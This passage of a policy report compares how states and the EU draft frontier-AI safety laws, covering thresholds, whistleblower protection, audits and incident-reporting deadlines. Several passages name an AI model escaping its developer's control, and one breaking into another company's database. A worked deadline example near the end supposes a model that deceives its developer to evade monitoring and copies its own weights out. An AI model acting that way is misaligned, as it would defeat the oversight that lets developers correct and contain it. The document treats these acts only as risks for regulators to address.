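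Florida started from the national model building codes but changed them to put heavy emphasis on wind engineering. The best evidence that modern codes work therefore comes from a code that a state had adapted to its main hazard, and it does not support copying every provision word for word.

A related paper, *Demonstrating the intensive benefit to the local implementation of a statewide building code* (2016), examined enforcement, using insurers' ratings of how strong each community's code is and how well officials enforce it. The statewide code reduced losses by about 72%, and good local administration and enforcement brought a further reduction of 15 to 25%. Florida's builders need permits and face inspections everywhere, so the study compares better enforcement with worse. It can't show how much the code would reduce losses if nobody inspected anything, a situation closer to that of a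 frontier developer whose framework no outsider can check.

A modest building code may still be better than none if officials enforce it. In *The role of building codes in reducing natural disaster property losses*, Czajkowski and Simmons draw that conclusion from hail damage in Missouri. This is the best argument for adopting part of a standard where a legislature would otherwise pass nothing.

### What local changes cost

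None of these studies isolates the effect of an amendment. That would require comparing similar buildings hit by the same storm, some built under the full standard and others under a weaker, amended version. Conditions in one Florida county happened to come fairly close to this.

Lee County wrote its own coastal building code in the mid-1970s, but switched to the national flood insurance programme's minimum standards when it joined the programme in 1984. Hurricane Charley struck in 2004 with winds of nearly 150 miles per hour. *Do Coastal Building Codes Make Stronger Houses?* (Dehring and Halek, 2014) compared damage to 264 homes on the county's barrier islands, using building permits to tell which rules applied to each.

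In the zones subject to rising floodwater but not to storm waves, homes built under the national standards were more likely to be damaged. Those that were damaged had almost 57% more damage than similarly located homes built under the old county code. This seems to be because the national standards were weaker there. Of 200 homes for which Dehring and Halek could compare the rules, the switch lowered the required elevation for 71, by one to four feet, and raised it for only 17. Foundations also mattered. Among damaged homes built after the switch, the 21 that would have needed deep piles under the old code lost an average of 26% of their structure, compared with 18% for the 57 that would not. The researchers also found more damage to floors and interior walls, as flooding would cause.

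The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. The evidence comes from one storm in one county, and the lower elevations explain only part of the difference. Dehring and Halek suggest that a government-backed code may also have made owners less careful. A second result is harder to explain by weaker rules. In 1991 Florida moved a coastal line inland, which brought more land under special design requirements. Yet homes built on the seaward side after the move suffered 47.5% more damage than similarly located homes built before it. The researchers could not explain this. Newer homes on these islands may have done worse for reasons unrelated to the code.

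Still, Lee County weakened its rules by adopting a national text in full, because that text replaced a stricter local one. A legislature considering a model standard should therefore compare the standard with existing law as well as with any amended version it might adopt.

Florida's Panhandle is a clearer example of an exemption. *Characteristics of Resilient Cities and the Positive Impacts of Building Codes* (Simmons and Czajkowski, 2019) explains that the 2002 statewide code excused cities there from some expensive rules on protecting buildings from flying debris, partly because of a belief that violent hurricanes were less likely in that part of the state. After the hurricanes of 2004 and 2005 showed otherwise, the state ended the exemption in 2007. The Panhandle cities then improved their code-enforcement ratings more than any other group, although some had begun to improve voluntarily.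 The study measured ratings, so it does not estimate how much damage to homes the exemption caused.

There is also some evidence that a local addition to a model standard can be worth copying. Moore, Oklahoma, adopted a relatively strict wind code after a tornado in 2013 killed 24 people and caused $2 billion in damage. In *Building for Disaster*, Czajkowski, Simmons and Done project that the same rules would return $3 for every $1 if the whole state adopted them, counting only property damage. Other states may likewise want to copy the audits in Illinois.

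The evidence that good codes reduce losses is strong, but the evidence on how much of that benefit amendments remove consists of one small study and some suggestive cases. The benefit of $11 for each dollar spent is for a whole code, and deleting a tenth of the code won't necessarily remove a tenth of the benefit. The deleted tenth might contain a rule on flying debris that matters only on the coast, or the rule requiring the nails that hold the roof on.

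### Signing the EU Code by chapter

The EU's Code of Practice lets companies, rather than governments, choose which parts to adopt. It has separate chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security in EU's AI code of practice* (2025) reports that xAI would sign the third. TechInformed adds that the company criticized the rest for "overreach" and that Meta rejected the entire Code as too restrictive.

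Little had changed by September 2026. The European Commission's list still had xAI in a separate entry and did not include Meta or the large Chinese developers, though Accexible, the first name on it in April, had gone. The Code also covers fewer companies on safety than the number of signatures suggests, because only the few with the most advanced models have legal duties corresponding to the safety chapter.

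Signing one chapter changed how xAI must prove that it complies with the AI Act, but the Act's duties on transparency and copyright still apply to it. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* (2025), for companies that follow the Code, the Commission will focus on checking that they do. Other companies must report their measures to the AI Office and explain how those measures satisfy the Act. They may also face more requests for information and for access to their models, because the regulator will know less about what they do.

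The FAQ suggests that one way to give that explanation is a gap analysis comparing the company's measures with those in the Code. A company that refuses to sign may therefore still measure itself against the Code. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that signatories also expected smaller fines. These expectations all date from the summer of 2025, so they are weak evidence of how the AI Office has treated xAI or Meta since.

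This kind of omission is fairly safe for two reasons. The chapters deal with different subjects, so a missing promise about copyright does not stop anyone from checking a promise about dangerous capabilities. More importantly, the AI Act still applies. A country that enacted only the safety chapter would have no such statute to fall back on, so whatever it left out would not be law there.

A company that refuses to sign one text may still sign another. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that both Meta and xAI signed a White House commitment on independent audits and internal controls in September 2026. But that commitment is voluntary, so a company that abandons part of it is not still bound by an underlying legal duty, as it would be in Europe.

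### Connecticut takes the whistleblower section

Connecticut has gone furthest in adopting only one part of the American model. A more comprehensive AI bill passed the state Senate in 2025 but failed after Governor Ned Lamont threatened a veto. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five* describes its 2026 successor as a collection of narrower obligations, on subjects from chatbots to layoff notices. The successor's section on frontier models took effect on October 1, 2026.

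One section of the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) restricts retaliation against employees who report catastrophic risks. It also requires large frontier developers to set up an anonymous internal reporting channel by January 1, 2027, and to share the reports with their officers and directors at least quarterly. It does not require developers to publish a framework, report incidents to the state or undergo an audit. New York did the opposite, requiring a framework but including no whistleblower protection.

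Morrison Foerster's *Connecticut Enacts Sweeping AI Law* (2026) notes that Connecticut uses the same computing and revenue thresholds as California and New York. Davis Polk's *Connecticut’s AI legislation* says that the state's whistleblower terms "largely mirror" California's, which is fair, although several differences matter.

| Subject | California | Connecticut | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework, model reports, incident reports | Required | Absent | Omission |
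| A model evading control, as a catastrophic risk | Included | Absent | Weaker |
| Updates to an employee who uses the internal channel | Monthly | "Reasonable" | Weaker |
| Company's burden of proof after a dismissal | Clear and convincing evidence | No such rule in the section | Weaker |
| Staff who work on theft of model weights | Covered if the risk is of death or injury | Also covered if the risk is of property loss | Stronger |

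The missing words about evading control are easy to overlook because the definition keeps the figures of 50 people and $1 billion. This section would protect an engineer who reported a model escaping its developer's control only if the engineer could connect the escape with a weapon, a cyberattack or a serious crime. The definition of covered employees still includes loss of control, so an engineer could be covered for working on that risk and yet have no protection when reporting it.

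It is also unclear whether the section bans retaliation itself. It forbids a developer from making or enforcing a rule, policy or contract that allows a manager to retaliate. Davis Polk reads this as a ban on retaliation, which is surely what the legislators wanted. But a company could argue that a manager's decision to dismiss one employee was not a policy, and a court would have to decide.

The penalty is at most $1,000 per violation, a thousandth of California's maximum for breaking its framework rules. The fine alone will not deter a company with $500 million in revenue. The Attorney General's other powers are probably more useful. The Attorney General can seek a court order, which stays in force during an appeal, and recover the state's legal costs if the state wins.

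How well Connecticut's section works depends on other states' laws. It gives employees a way to warn their own company, but it does not send those warnings to the state or require the company to make promises that an employee could accuse it of breaking. For now, California's law supplies those promises, because a large developer operating in both states must already publish a framework and follow it. If Congress preempted the California law, Connecticut's section might remain in force but lose much of its usefulness.

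The section still has some value as a first step. It costs the state almost nothing and protects a few people who would otherwise take a greater risk. It also needs no technical staff, so Connecticut has avoided the problem of the small country that collects reports it can't understand. But the section provides only the checking half of a safety law, and legislators elsewhere shouldn't count it as a light version of SB 53.

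### When an omission is safe

For every duty that stays in the bill, the drafters should write down who would discover a breach and how. They should then cross out every answer that depends on a provision they want to omit. If a duty has no answers left, the omission has disabled it. They should test all the proposed cuts together, because audits and whistleblower protection can each look unnecessary while the other is still in the bill.

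The drafters should also identify any other law that covers what they leave out. In Europe that law is the AI Act, which the EU controls. Connecticut relies on a California statute, which California can amend or Congress can preempt without Connecticut's consent. A legislature in Connecticut's position could enact the missing duties now but have them take effect only if California's cease to apply, so developers would face no added compliance costs in the meantime.

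Low local risk can justify omitting part of a building code, and FEMA's test covers only hazards for which a place is at high risk. This justification rarely applies to frontier AI, because a model that helps someone attack a power grid is no less dangerous to a state that has no AI developers. States can also misjudge local risk, as Florida did with hurricanes in the Panhandle, even though hurricanes have a long record.

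### When an amendment is safe

Drafters can detect most weakening by trying to describe a company that would obey the amended clause but break the original. If they can't, the amendment is at least as strict. Replacing a 15-day reporting deadline with a 72-hour one passes this test if both periods start at the same moment. Connecticut's requirement for "reasonable" updates fails because a company could reasonably send one every two months, which would break the original clause. An amendment that fails may still be right, but its sponsor should have to defend it as a reduction in protection, not as a tidier way of saying the same thing.

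They should apply the same test to the state's existing law. Lee County's officials could have kept the old code's requirements for higher elevations and stronger foundations when they joined the national programme, because the programme's standards were minimums. Likewise, a state with a good whistleblower statute should make sure that a narrower AI provision adds to that statute rather than replacing it.

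Anyone who proposes a weaker clause should have to say what it saves and for whom. The companies that would benefit can reasonably supply the first estimate, but the agency that will enforce the clause should check it. The benefit-cost ratio of the whole standard is not evidence for or against weakening one clause.

Finally, a weakened clause should expire unless the legislature renews it. The Panhandle exemption lasted about five years, and only two seasons of hurricanes discredited it. An expiry date would make legislators review the clause without waiting for a disaster. In the meantime, they could require companies to report how often they use the clause.

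## Drafting rules of one's own

Sometimes a legislature cannot get what it needs by cutting or amending an existing text. In the simplest case, no text covers the risk. When Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in California in February 2024, no other state or national bill had focused on extreme risks from frontier models (Phillips-Robins and Singer, *The State of State AI Law*, 2025), so he had no statute to copy. Adapting a text may also take as long as writing a new one if the country's courts and agencies are very different from those the text was written for. Or legislators may want a rule that nobody has tried.

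Writing from scratch also lets drafters fit each duty to the people who will administer it. During work on Colorado's 2024 AI Act, someone suggested making companies file every risk assessment with the Attorney General. The drafters dropped the idea because the state might have lacked the storage for the files and the staff to read them, according to the lawyer David Stauss in Regulatory Oversight Podcast's *AI, Algorithms, and Accountability* (2026). Instead, companies had to carry out the assessments and hand them over only if asked.

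The drawbacks of drafting one's own rules are the time it takes, definitions that no company or court has applied, and pressure to rewrite the law once other jurisdictions settle on different rules.

### SB 1047

Wiener's bill, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024, text in AGORA), covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. It also covered versions fine-tuned (trained further on additional data) with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost of over $10 million.

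The cost test was meant to spare smaller companies, but it would have raised the computing threshold every time computing got cheaper. If 10^26 operations cost exactly $100 million and prices then halve, a developer can use 2 × 10^26 before the law applies. A new model could then fall outside the law even though it took as much computing as an older one that was covered. The developer would also have estimated the cost itself, from average market prices at the start of training, so an outsider could not easily have checked it.

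Before starting to train a covered model, a developer would have had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training and every copy of the model under the developer's control. Phillips-Robins and Singer report that the provision caused a debate about open-source models, which anyone can download and run. The final definition excluded copies that the developer did not control, such as those other people ran on their own computers. Developers would still have had to take reasonable care that modified versions did not pose unreasonable risks, which is much harder once the weights are public.

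Besides developers, the bill applied to anyone operating a computing cluster capable of at least 10^20 operations a second. At full capacity, such a cluster could reach 10^26 operations in under twelve days. When a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the operator had to record who the customer was, how it paid and what it wanted the computers for. The operator also had to judge whether the customer intended to train a covered model, and be able to shut down the machines. Critics worried about surveillance and about companies having to give business information to competitors.

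Developers could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. They had to have an independent audit every year from 2026. The maximum penalty for a violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety was 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, rising to 30% for later violations.

CSIS reports that experts thought even strong European supporters of AI safety would have found the bill too burdensome at the time. California's legislature passed it anyway, and Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

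Newsom said he vetoed SB 1047 because a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces his veto message and argues that nobody should believe it, because a broader bill would have been even more likely to get a veto. The post is openly partisan, but later events support it. A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which also applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, regardless of the setting in which they are used. The report he had commissioned in the meantime may have changed his mind, but more likely his objection to the bill's scope was never decisive.

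Amendments proposed by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee let a state body update SB 1047's definition of a covered model from 2027, and the final text kept a version of that power. This addressed another common criticism of the bill, that its compute threshold would become obsolete. SB 53 has no equivalent power, so in this respect the vetoed bill was better designed than its successor.

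### New York's bill and its replacement

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, three months before California enacted SB 53. According to Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, the act originally defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million, or one made by "knowledge distillation" from such a model at a cost above $5 million. Distillation uses a large model, or its output, to train a smaller model with similar abilities. CSIS thinks the clause was probably a response to DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025 that reportedly cost only $6 million.

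The clause would have worked badly for that purpose. The bill's duties applied only to "large developers", defined as companies that had spent more than $100 million on training frontier models. A company that had spent $6 million on one distilled model and nothing on other frontier models would have had no duties. CSIS adds that the bill would also not have covered small, powerful models made by other techniques.

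Other parts of the bill were stronger. A large developer could not deploy a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The bill did not say what made a risk unreasonable. It required companies to report safety incidents within 72 hours, including a model acting on its own "other than at the request of a user". An incident counted even if nobody was hurt, provided it was demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. This requirement might have covered a model breaking into another company's database, which SB 53 can miss.

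California already had a law when Governor Kathy Hochul had to decide on New York's bill. She signed it on December 19, 2025, after legislators reportedly agreed to amend it in January 2026. According to A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety And Education Act* (2026), she and the legislative leaders used California's law as the framework. The amendments removed the distillation clause and the ban on risky releases, and replaced the cost thresholds with California's revenue test. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

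Some of these changes weakened the law, but New York also strengthened it by adopting California's lower casualty figure of 50 and its coverage of models that escape human control. The late switch left companies with a statute that was about to change. In a client alert dated January 5, A&O Shearman described a law that it expected the legislature to amend within weeks, including a ban that would soon disappear.

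The original bill also appears to borrow from SB 1047. Its penalties of $10 million and $30 million match what SB 1047's 10% and 30% would produce for a model that cost $100 million to train. Legislators who draft their own bill can still copy another bill's choices without reconsidering them.

### Michigan and South Korea

Michigan's HB 4668, which the Republican representative Sarah Lightner introduced in June 2025, bases its threshold on spending instead of compute. CSIS says it would cover developers that had spent over $5 million on computing for a model and over $100 million on models in total during the previous 12 months. Spending is easier to understand than computing operations, but if the 12-month window works as CSIS describes, a company could fall outside the law after a year of low spending even though people were still using its models.

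Michigan's bill would require annual outside audits and penalise auditors who fail in their duties. CSIS warns that this could discourage independent researchers from evaluating models. But the bill lets developers decide whether and how to report incidents, so Michigan would be stricter than California on auditing but laxer on incident reporting.

South Korea was writing a national law, so it had to fit the rules into its own system of ministries and decrees. Its AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026 and covers much more than frontier safety, including support for the AI industry. Companies must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the life of any AI system above a compute threshold. The Act leaves the threshold to a presidential decree, which sets it at 10^26 operations, as in the American laws. The government can therefore change the threshold to match other countries' or differ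 from them without having the National Assembly amend the Act. The three models that CSIS counts above the threshold are all American, so for now the safety duty applies mainly to foreign companies.

### Colorado writes a law for other states

Colorado's 2024 AI Act covered discrimination by AI systems in decisions on jobs, loans, housing and similar matters, not frontier safety. But its drafters wanted to give other states a common text, and few American attempts to do that for AI are as well documented.

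The project grew out of privacy law. After Senator Robert Rodriguez got a consumer privacy act through Colorado's legislature in 2021, Connecticut senator James Maroney asked him how he did it. They and legislators from other states began discussing AI in 2022. Stauss calls it almost a miracle that the states' privacy laws ended up compatible, and says the group wanted to agree on definitions first this time. By October 2024 the group included over 200 lawmakers from more than 45 states, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *FPF no longer coordinates the Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group* (2024).

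Membership carried no obligations. In their open letter *Why now is the time to act on US state AI legislation* (IAPP), the lawmakers promised model drafts for 2025 but added that a draft by some members did not imply endorsement by the others. The signatories included Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act.

EPIC's *Colorado is first state to pass broad AI legislation* (2024) notes that Colorado's act closely followed a Connecticut bill by Maroney. Connecticut's Senate passed that bill, but it died in the House after Governor Lamont threatened a veto. IAPP's *Colorado awaits fate of AI regulation bill* says Lamont wanted states to work together on the issue. The sponsors could reasonably have thought they were doing so with their similar bills.

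Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's version in May 2024 "with reservations" and, in a letter that day, asked for changes before it took effect (Bloomberg Government, *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes*, 2024). A month later, the governor, the attorney general and the bill's sponsor promised in a joint letter to keep the law consistent with forthcoming rules elsewhere and said they were open to delaying it (Polis, Weiser and Rodriguez, 2024). Colorado's immediate request to change its own law gave other states little reason to copy it.

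Virginia's legislature passed a similar bill, which many considered friendlier to business, but Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed it in March 2025 as "burdensome" (Davis Polk's *Virginia governor vetoes AI bill targeting algorithmic discrimination*). Pluribus News reported that Giovanni Capriglione, a Texas Republican on the group's steering committee, had abandoned his Colorado-style bill for one mainly about the state government's own use of AI. The Future of Privacy Forum, which had been running the meetings, withdrew in February 2025 after critics accused it of importing European regulation. The forum denied this, but Rodriguez had said publicly that Colorado's risk-based approach was largely modelled on the EU's AI Act (Iyer, 2024, *Colorado and Virginia Legislators Discuss Approaches to AI*), a link that had become a political liability by the time the forum withdrew.

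So Colorado had no other state's law to harmonise with, and its delays gave opponents more time. Legislators and businesses failed to agree on changes in two sessions in 2025, and the legislature postponed the act to June 2026, according to Axios' *Colorado lawmakers introduce new AI rules* (2026). Elon Musk's xAI and the US Justice Department then challenged it in court. In May 2026 a new law replaced it. The new law drops the duty of care, the risk-management programmes and the impact assessments (National Law Review, 2026, *Colorado’s New AI Act Targets Automated Decision-Making for Consequential Decisions*). It keeps mostly notices, explanations after an adverse decision and some consumer rights. Rodriguez sponsored this law too, but told a committee that he was unhappy with it and that technology companies had spent "massive amounts of money" on the issue (Woodruff, 2026, *‘Massive amounts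 of money’ doomed Colorado’s landmark 2024 AI law, sponsor says*).

In early December 2026 even the replacement law was not yet in force. Colorado adopted the rules for it on November 19, and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027 (National Law Review, *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection*). Enforcement may start later, because a court order gives xAI 28 days after the rules' adoption to ask for an injunction and bars the Attorney General from enforcing the law until 14 days after the court rules on that request (Moore & Van Allen, *Colorado ADMT Act Update*, 2026). Four years after the group began work, nobody has had to comply with anything it wrote for Colorado, so there is no evidence on whether the original duties would have reduced discrimination.

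### Did the heavier bills fail because they were worse?

CSIS concludes that the heaviest state approaches to frontier AI failed to gain traction while more moderate ones became law. That fairly describes SB 1047 and the June 2025 RAISE bill, and Colorado had a similar experience with a different kind of AI law. These outcomes don't imply that legislatures should avoid writing their own rules.

A law can be bespoke without being heavy. California wrote SB 53 itself, and it is the most successful of the light texts. Massachusetts has a light bill close to California's wording, but it had not passed by June 2026. Illinois made its law heavier by adding audits, and no House member voted against it.

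Legislators also supported the heavy bills. SB 1047 and the RAISE bill each won majorities in both chambers, but one governor vetoed the first and another renegotiated the second. Companies lobbied hard on both. With so few bills, the two governors' decisions account for most of the pattern, which might have been different under other governors.

Enactment is a poor test of a provision's quality. None of the failed provisions ever applied to a developer, so nobody knows whether they would have prevented an accident or just generated paperwork. Their drafting is easier to judge. New York's distillation clause and the cost thresholds had real defects. The ban on unreasonable risk was vague, but courts often apply vague standards of reasonableness, and a company that finds the standard too uncertain can ask for guidance, which SB 1047 required a state agency to issue.

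CSIS's finding is therefore mostly evidence about political support between 2024 and mid-2026. A sponsor can use it to estimate a bill's chances, but the estimate may already be out of date because several ideas that legislators or governors rejected have since returned.

| Idea | Early version | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Annual independent audits | SB 1047, Michigan's bill | Illinois enacted them |
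| 72-hour incident reports | SB 1047 | New York enacted them in the RAISE Act |
| Monthly updates to an employee who raises a concern | SB 1047 | California enacted them in SB 53 |
| Ban on releases that pose too much risk | SB 1047, June 2025 RAISE bill | Absent from the three state laws, but the EU Code has a similar rule |
| Ability to shut a model down | SB 1047 | Back in Californian proposals in 2026 |
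| Customer checks by computing clusters | SB 1047 | Absent from the other eight texts CSIS compared |

Even a vetoed bill can thus supply wording for later laws. The work on SB 1047 was not wasted, though this is little comfort to a legislator who wants protection now. CSIS also expects the argument for a legal duty to hold back dangerous models to grow stronger as restricted releases like that of Anthropic's Mythos become more common.

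### When to draft afresh

A single added section can often fill a gap in the available texts, so a gap alone doesn't justify drafting a new one. Illinois added its audit requirement this way and kept the rest of California's structure. Drafting a new text makes sense when the rule needs a different structure, for example because it regulates companies that none of the existing laws cover. SB 1047's duties on computing clusters could not have fitted into a law that applies only to developers. A new text also makes sense for a country like South Korea, where most of a borrowed American statute would refer to institutions that don't exist there.

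Even when drafters write their own rules, they should borrow whatever they have no reason to change. If a state wants to test a new kind of audit, inventing its own definition of a frontier model as well adds cost and makes the results harder to compare. South Korea's use of a decree to set numbers is also worth copying, because numbers go out of date faster than duties.

Before the bill leaves committee, staff should list real companies and models and work out which ones it would cover. The list should include awkward cases, such as a small firm that has distilled someone else's model, a company whose spending has just fallen and a developer whose computing costs have halved. This takes little effort and would have exposed most of the defects described above.

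A state's own rules can serve as an experiment only if they take effect. If the governor has not agreed to the main provisions, the legislature may spend two years on a bill that never does, and other states will learn only that it was unpopular. Sponsors should settle the main provisions with the governor before the final vote and set a start date they are prepared to defend. If they expect to lose some of the new provisions later, they should put each in its own section, so that a future legislature can repeal one without reopening the whole law.

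## Going through the text provision by provision

A drafter who borrows another state's law has to decide, clause by clause, whether to keep the original wording. Some changes are expensive for companies and regulators, while others cost almost nothing. New York and Illinois both worked from California's statute, and between them made both kinds of change.

### Match, raise or leave to local choice

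For each change, drafters can ask what a company that already complies with the common text would have to do differently.

Drafters should keep the common wording if changing it would make a company judge the same facts twice. This applies to definitions, thresholds, incident categories and report formats. If two states define a safety incident differently, the company has to test every suspicious event against both definitions, and nobody can add up the two states' totals.

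Drafters can safely make deadlines, reviews and levels of detail stricter, as long as a company that meets the stricter duty also meets the looser one. For example, a report filed within 72 hours also meets a 15-day deadline. This doesn't work when two duties conflict. A company can't keep a record for five years to satisfy one state and destroy the same record after three to satisfy another.

Differences between states burden companies least in provisions about the state itself: which agency receives the reports, who can sue, how high the fines are, who pays for the regulator and how the law fits the state's employment law. A higher fine in one state doesn't require a company to adopt a second set of safety procedures. These choices can still matter a great deal for safety. Connecticut's maximum penalty of $1,000, for example, gives companies little reason to obey.

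The common definition is sometimes bad. California's definition of a critical safety incident, for example, leaves out most cases in which a model escapes without hurting anyone. A state that wants reports of such cases should keep California's four categories word for word and add a fifth. Everything reportable in California is then also reportable in the new state, and officials can compare totals for the original four categories across states.

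### What New York and Illinois did with California's text

Anyone comparing the three laws should work from the enacted texts: the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* as amended, and the Illinois General Assembly's SB 315. Published summaries conflict on points as basic as New York's casualty threshold and Illinois's reporting deadline.

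Superseded drafts probably explain some of the confusion. An early analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee describes a version of SB 53 with a threshold of 100 deaths, and the June 2025 RAISE bill also used 100. All three enacted laws set the threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. On March 27, 2026, New York's governor signed an amendment replacing the version she had already signed, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Gluck's comparison of the California and New York laws still attributes to New York a "demonstrable evidence" test that the amended act does not contain. Law firms also disagree about the day Governor Pritzker signed the Illinois law. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) gives July 6, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort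 to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives July 7.

| Provision | Best treatment | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model; large frontier developer | Match | Over 10^26 operations; over $500 million in revenue | Same | Same |
| Catastrophic risk | Match | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident of a listed kind | Same | Same |
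| Critical safety incident | Match | Four categories | Same | Same |
| State's form for incident reports | Match | Date, reasons, short statement, whether internal use was involved | Same | Same |
| Deadline if danger is imminent | Raise | 24 hours | Same | Same |
| Deadline for other incidents | Raise | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief | 72 hours from reasonable belief |
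| Frontier AI framework | Raise | How the developer "approaches" ten topics | "In detail", how it "handles" the same ten | California's wording, from 2028 |
| Independent audit | Raise | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Recipient of reports | Local | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
| Registration and fees | Local | None | Renewal every two years | Renewal every year |
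| General power to make rules | Local | None | Yes | None |
| Maximum penalty | Local | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |
| Whistleblower section | Local | Yes | None | Yes, with fewer remedies |

The provisions that most need to match across the three laws do match, including their exclusions. For example, none of the laws counts a risk from information that people could find elsewhere in much the same form.

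Davis Wright Tremaine's description of the laws as "substantially harmonized" is therefore fair. The industry group NetChoice argued in *VETO Letter SB 315* (2026) that it was misleading to claim Illinois had aligned its law with the other two, because SB 315 "goes materially further". It does go further, in the duties it adds. A company that already complies with California's law has to report incidents sooner, register in two states, pay two fees, write its framework in more detail and hire an auditor, but it does not have to work out again which of its models the law covers or what counts as a catastrophe.

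New York created the registration duty, and Illinois copied it. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in either state until it has paid its share of the regulator's costs and filed a statement of its names, addresses, main owners and contacts. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is a very small sum for a company of this size.

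The fee is the more useful part. If the regulator's office cost a hypothetical $2 million a year and five companies split that equally, each would pay $400,000. A state that cannot afford staff who can understand a risk assessment could use the fee to make developers pay for them.

New York's office can also issue rules to implement the act and can consider requiring more information, such as details that emerge after an incident. California's law includes no duty to answer follow-up questions, and a New York rule of this kind could make up for that. New York's office may share incident reports and internal-use summaries with "other governmental entities". California and Illinois each list who may receive incident reports, and neither list includes foreign governments. New York's phrase seems broad enough to include a foreign regulator, so a small country that wants copies of these reports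 might do well to ask New York first.

Other provisions of the New York act make sense only in that state. The act exempts both Empire AI, the state's research computing consortium, and academic research at accredited colleges in the state. A legislature copying the act would have to decide whether any local institutions deserve the same treatment.

### Whistleblower rules and local employment law

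New York's law has no whistleblower section, so employees there must rely on general employment law. Illinois legislators adopted most of California's section and also amended the state's existing Whistleblower Act. Their rules are stronger than California's in some ways and weaker in others.

The amendment to the Whistleblower Act protects any employee who in good faith discloses, or threatens to disclose, a violation of the AI law. The Act already protected employees who told a supervisor or a government agency about a substantial and specific danger to public safety, even if no law was broken. An engineer outside the safety team therefore has protection in Illinois that SB 53 gives only to safety staff.

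The section for safety staff is weaker. It leaves out a court's power to award attorney's fees to a successful employee, the rule that the company must prove its innocence by clear and convincing evidence, and the employee's right to ask for a court order while the case continues.

The whistleblower section of Illinois's act may not even have its own enforcement mechanism. The act's penalty section does not mention retaliation, and another clause, like one in New York's act, says the law creates no private right to sue. That clause does not harm whistleblowers in New York, because the act there gives them no special rights. But Illinois took its whistleblower section from California, where employees can sue under the section itself. An Illinois employee would presumably have to sue under the Whistleblower Act instead. Drafters who combine clauses from two states should check them against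 each other as well as against local law.

California also defines a critical safety incident twice. The definition in its Labor Code, which applies to whistleblowers, covers all foundation models and includes theft of model weights that damages property. Illinois uses only the other, narrower definition, including for whistleblowers. This is simpler, but it may protect fewer employees. Someone whose job is to prevent property losses from stolen weights counts as a covered employee in California and Connecticut, but perhaps not in Illinois.

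### Why different deadlines cost little

Suppose that at 9 a.m. on Monday, March 1, 2027, an engineer finds logs suggesting that a frontier model has deceived its developer to evade monitoring, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The logs are enough to support a reasonable belief that this happened. Investigators confirm it at 3 p.m. on Thursday, March 4.

| Law | When the clock starts | When the report is due |
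|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Reasonable belief | Thursday, March 4, 9 a.m. |
| New York | Reasonable belief, or possibly determination | Thursday, March 4, 9 a.m., or possibly Sunday, March 7, 3 p.m. |
| California | Discovery | March 16, or March 19 if discovery means confirmation |
| EU Code | Awareness of the model's involvement in a serious incident | Probably no report, because nobody has suffered harm |

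If the company discovers that the model poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. This rule is the same in all three states.

New York's reporting deadline is uncertain because of the word "or". A developer must report within 72 hours of determining that an incident has occurred, or within 72 hours of learning facts that establish a reasonable belief that one has. Legislators surely meant whichever comes first, but a company could argue that it may choose either. On that reading, a company that took more than 12 days after discovery to reach a determination could report to New York later than to California. Illinois removed the problem by keeping only the reasonable-belief test, and other states should copy its version.

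The simplest course for the company is to meet Illinois's deadline and send the same page to all three states on Thursday morning. That is six hours before the investigators finish, so the 72-hour rule requires the company to report before it is sure. This is a small drawback because the report needs only basic facts and a short statement, and all three laws let the company amend it later.

The EU Code's deadlines range from two to fifteen days, depending on the harm, and run from when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement. If the engineer's logs had also recorded the model copying its own weights out of the company, the first report to the AI Office would be due on Saturday, March 6, under the five-day limit for cybersecurity breaches, so Thursday's filing would still be in time. Thursday would be too late only for a disruption of critical infrastructure, which the company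 would have to report by Wednesday.

The required contents of the reports add more work than the deadlines. Under the Code, as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page reproduces it, the initial report includes the chain of events, the company's response and its recommendations for the authorities. The company must then send updates at least every four weeks until the case is resolved, and a final report with a root-cause analysis within 60 days of resolving it.

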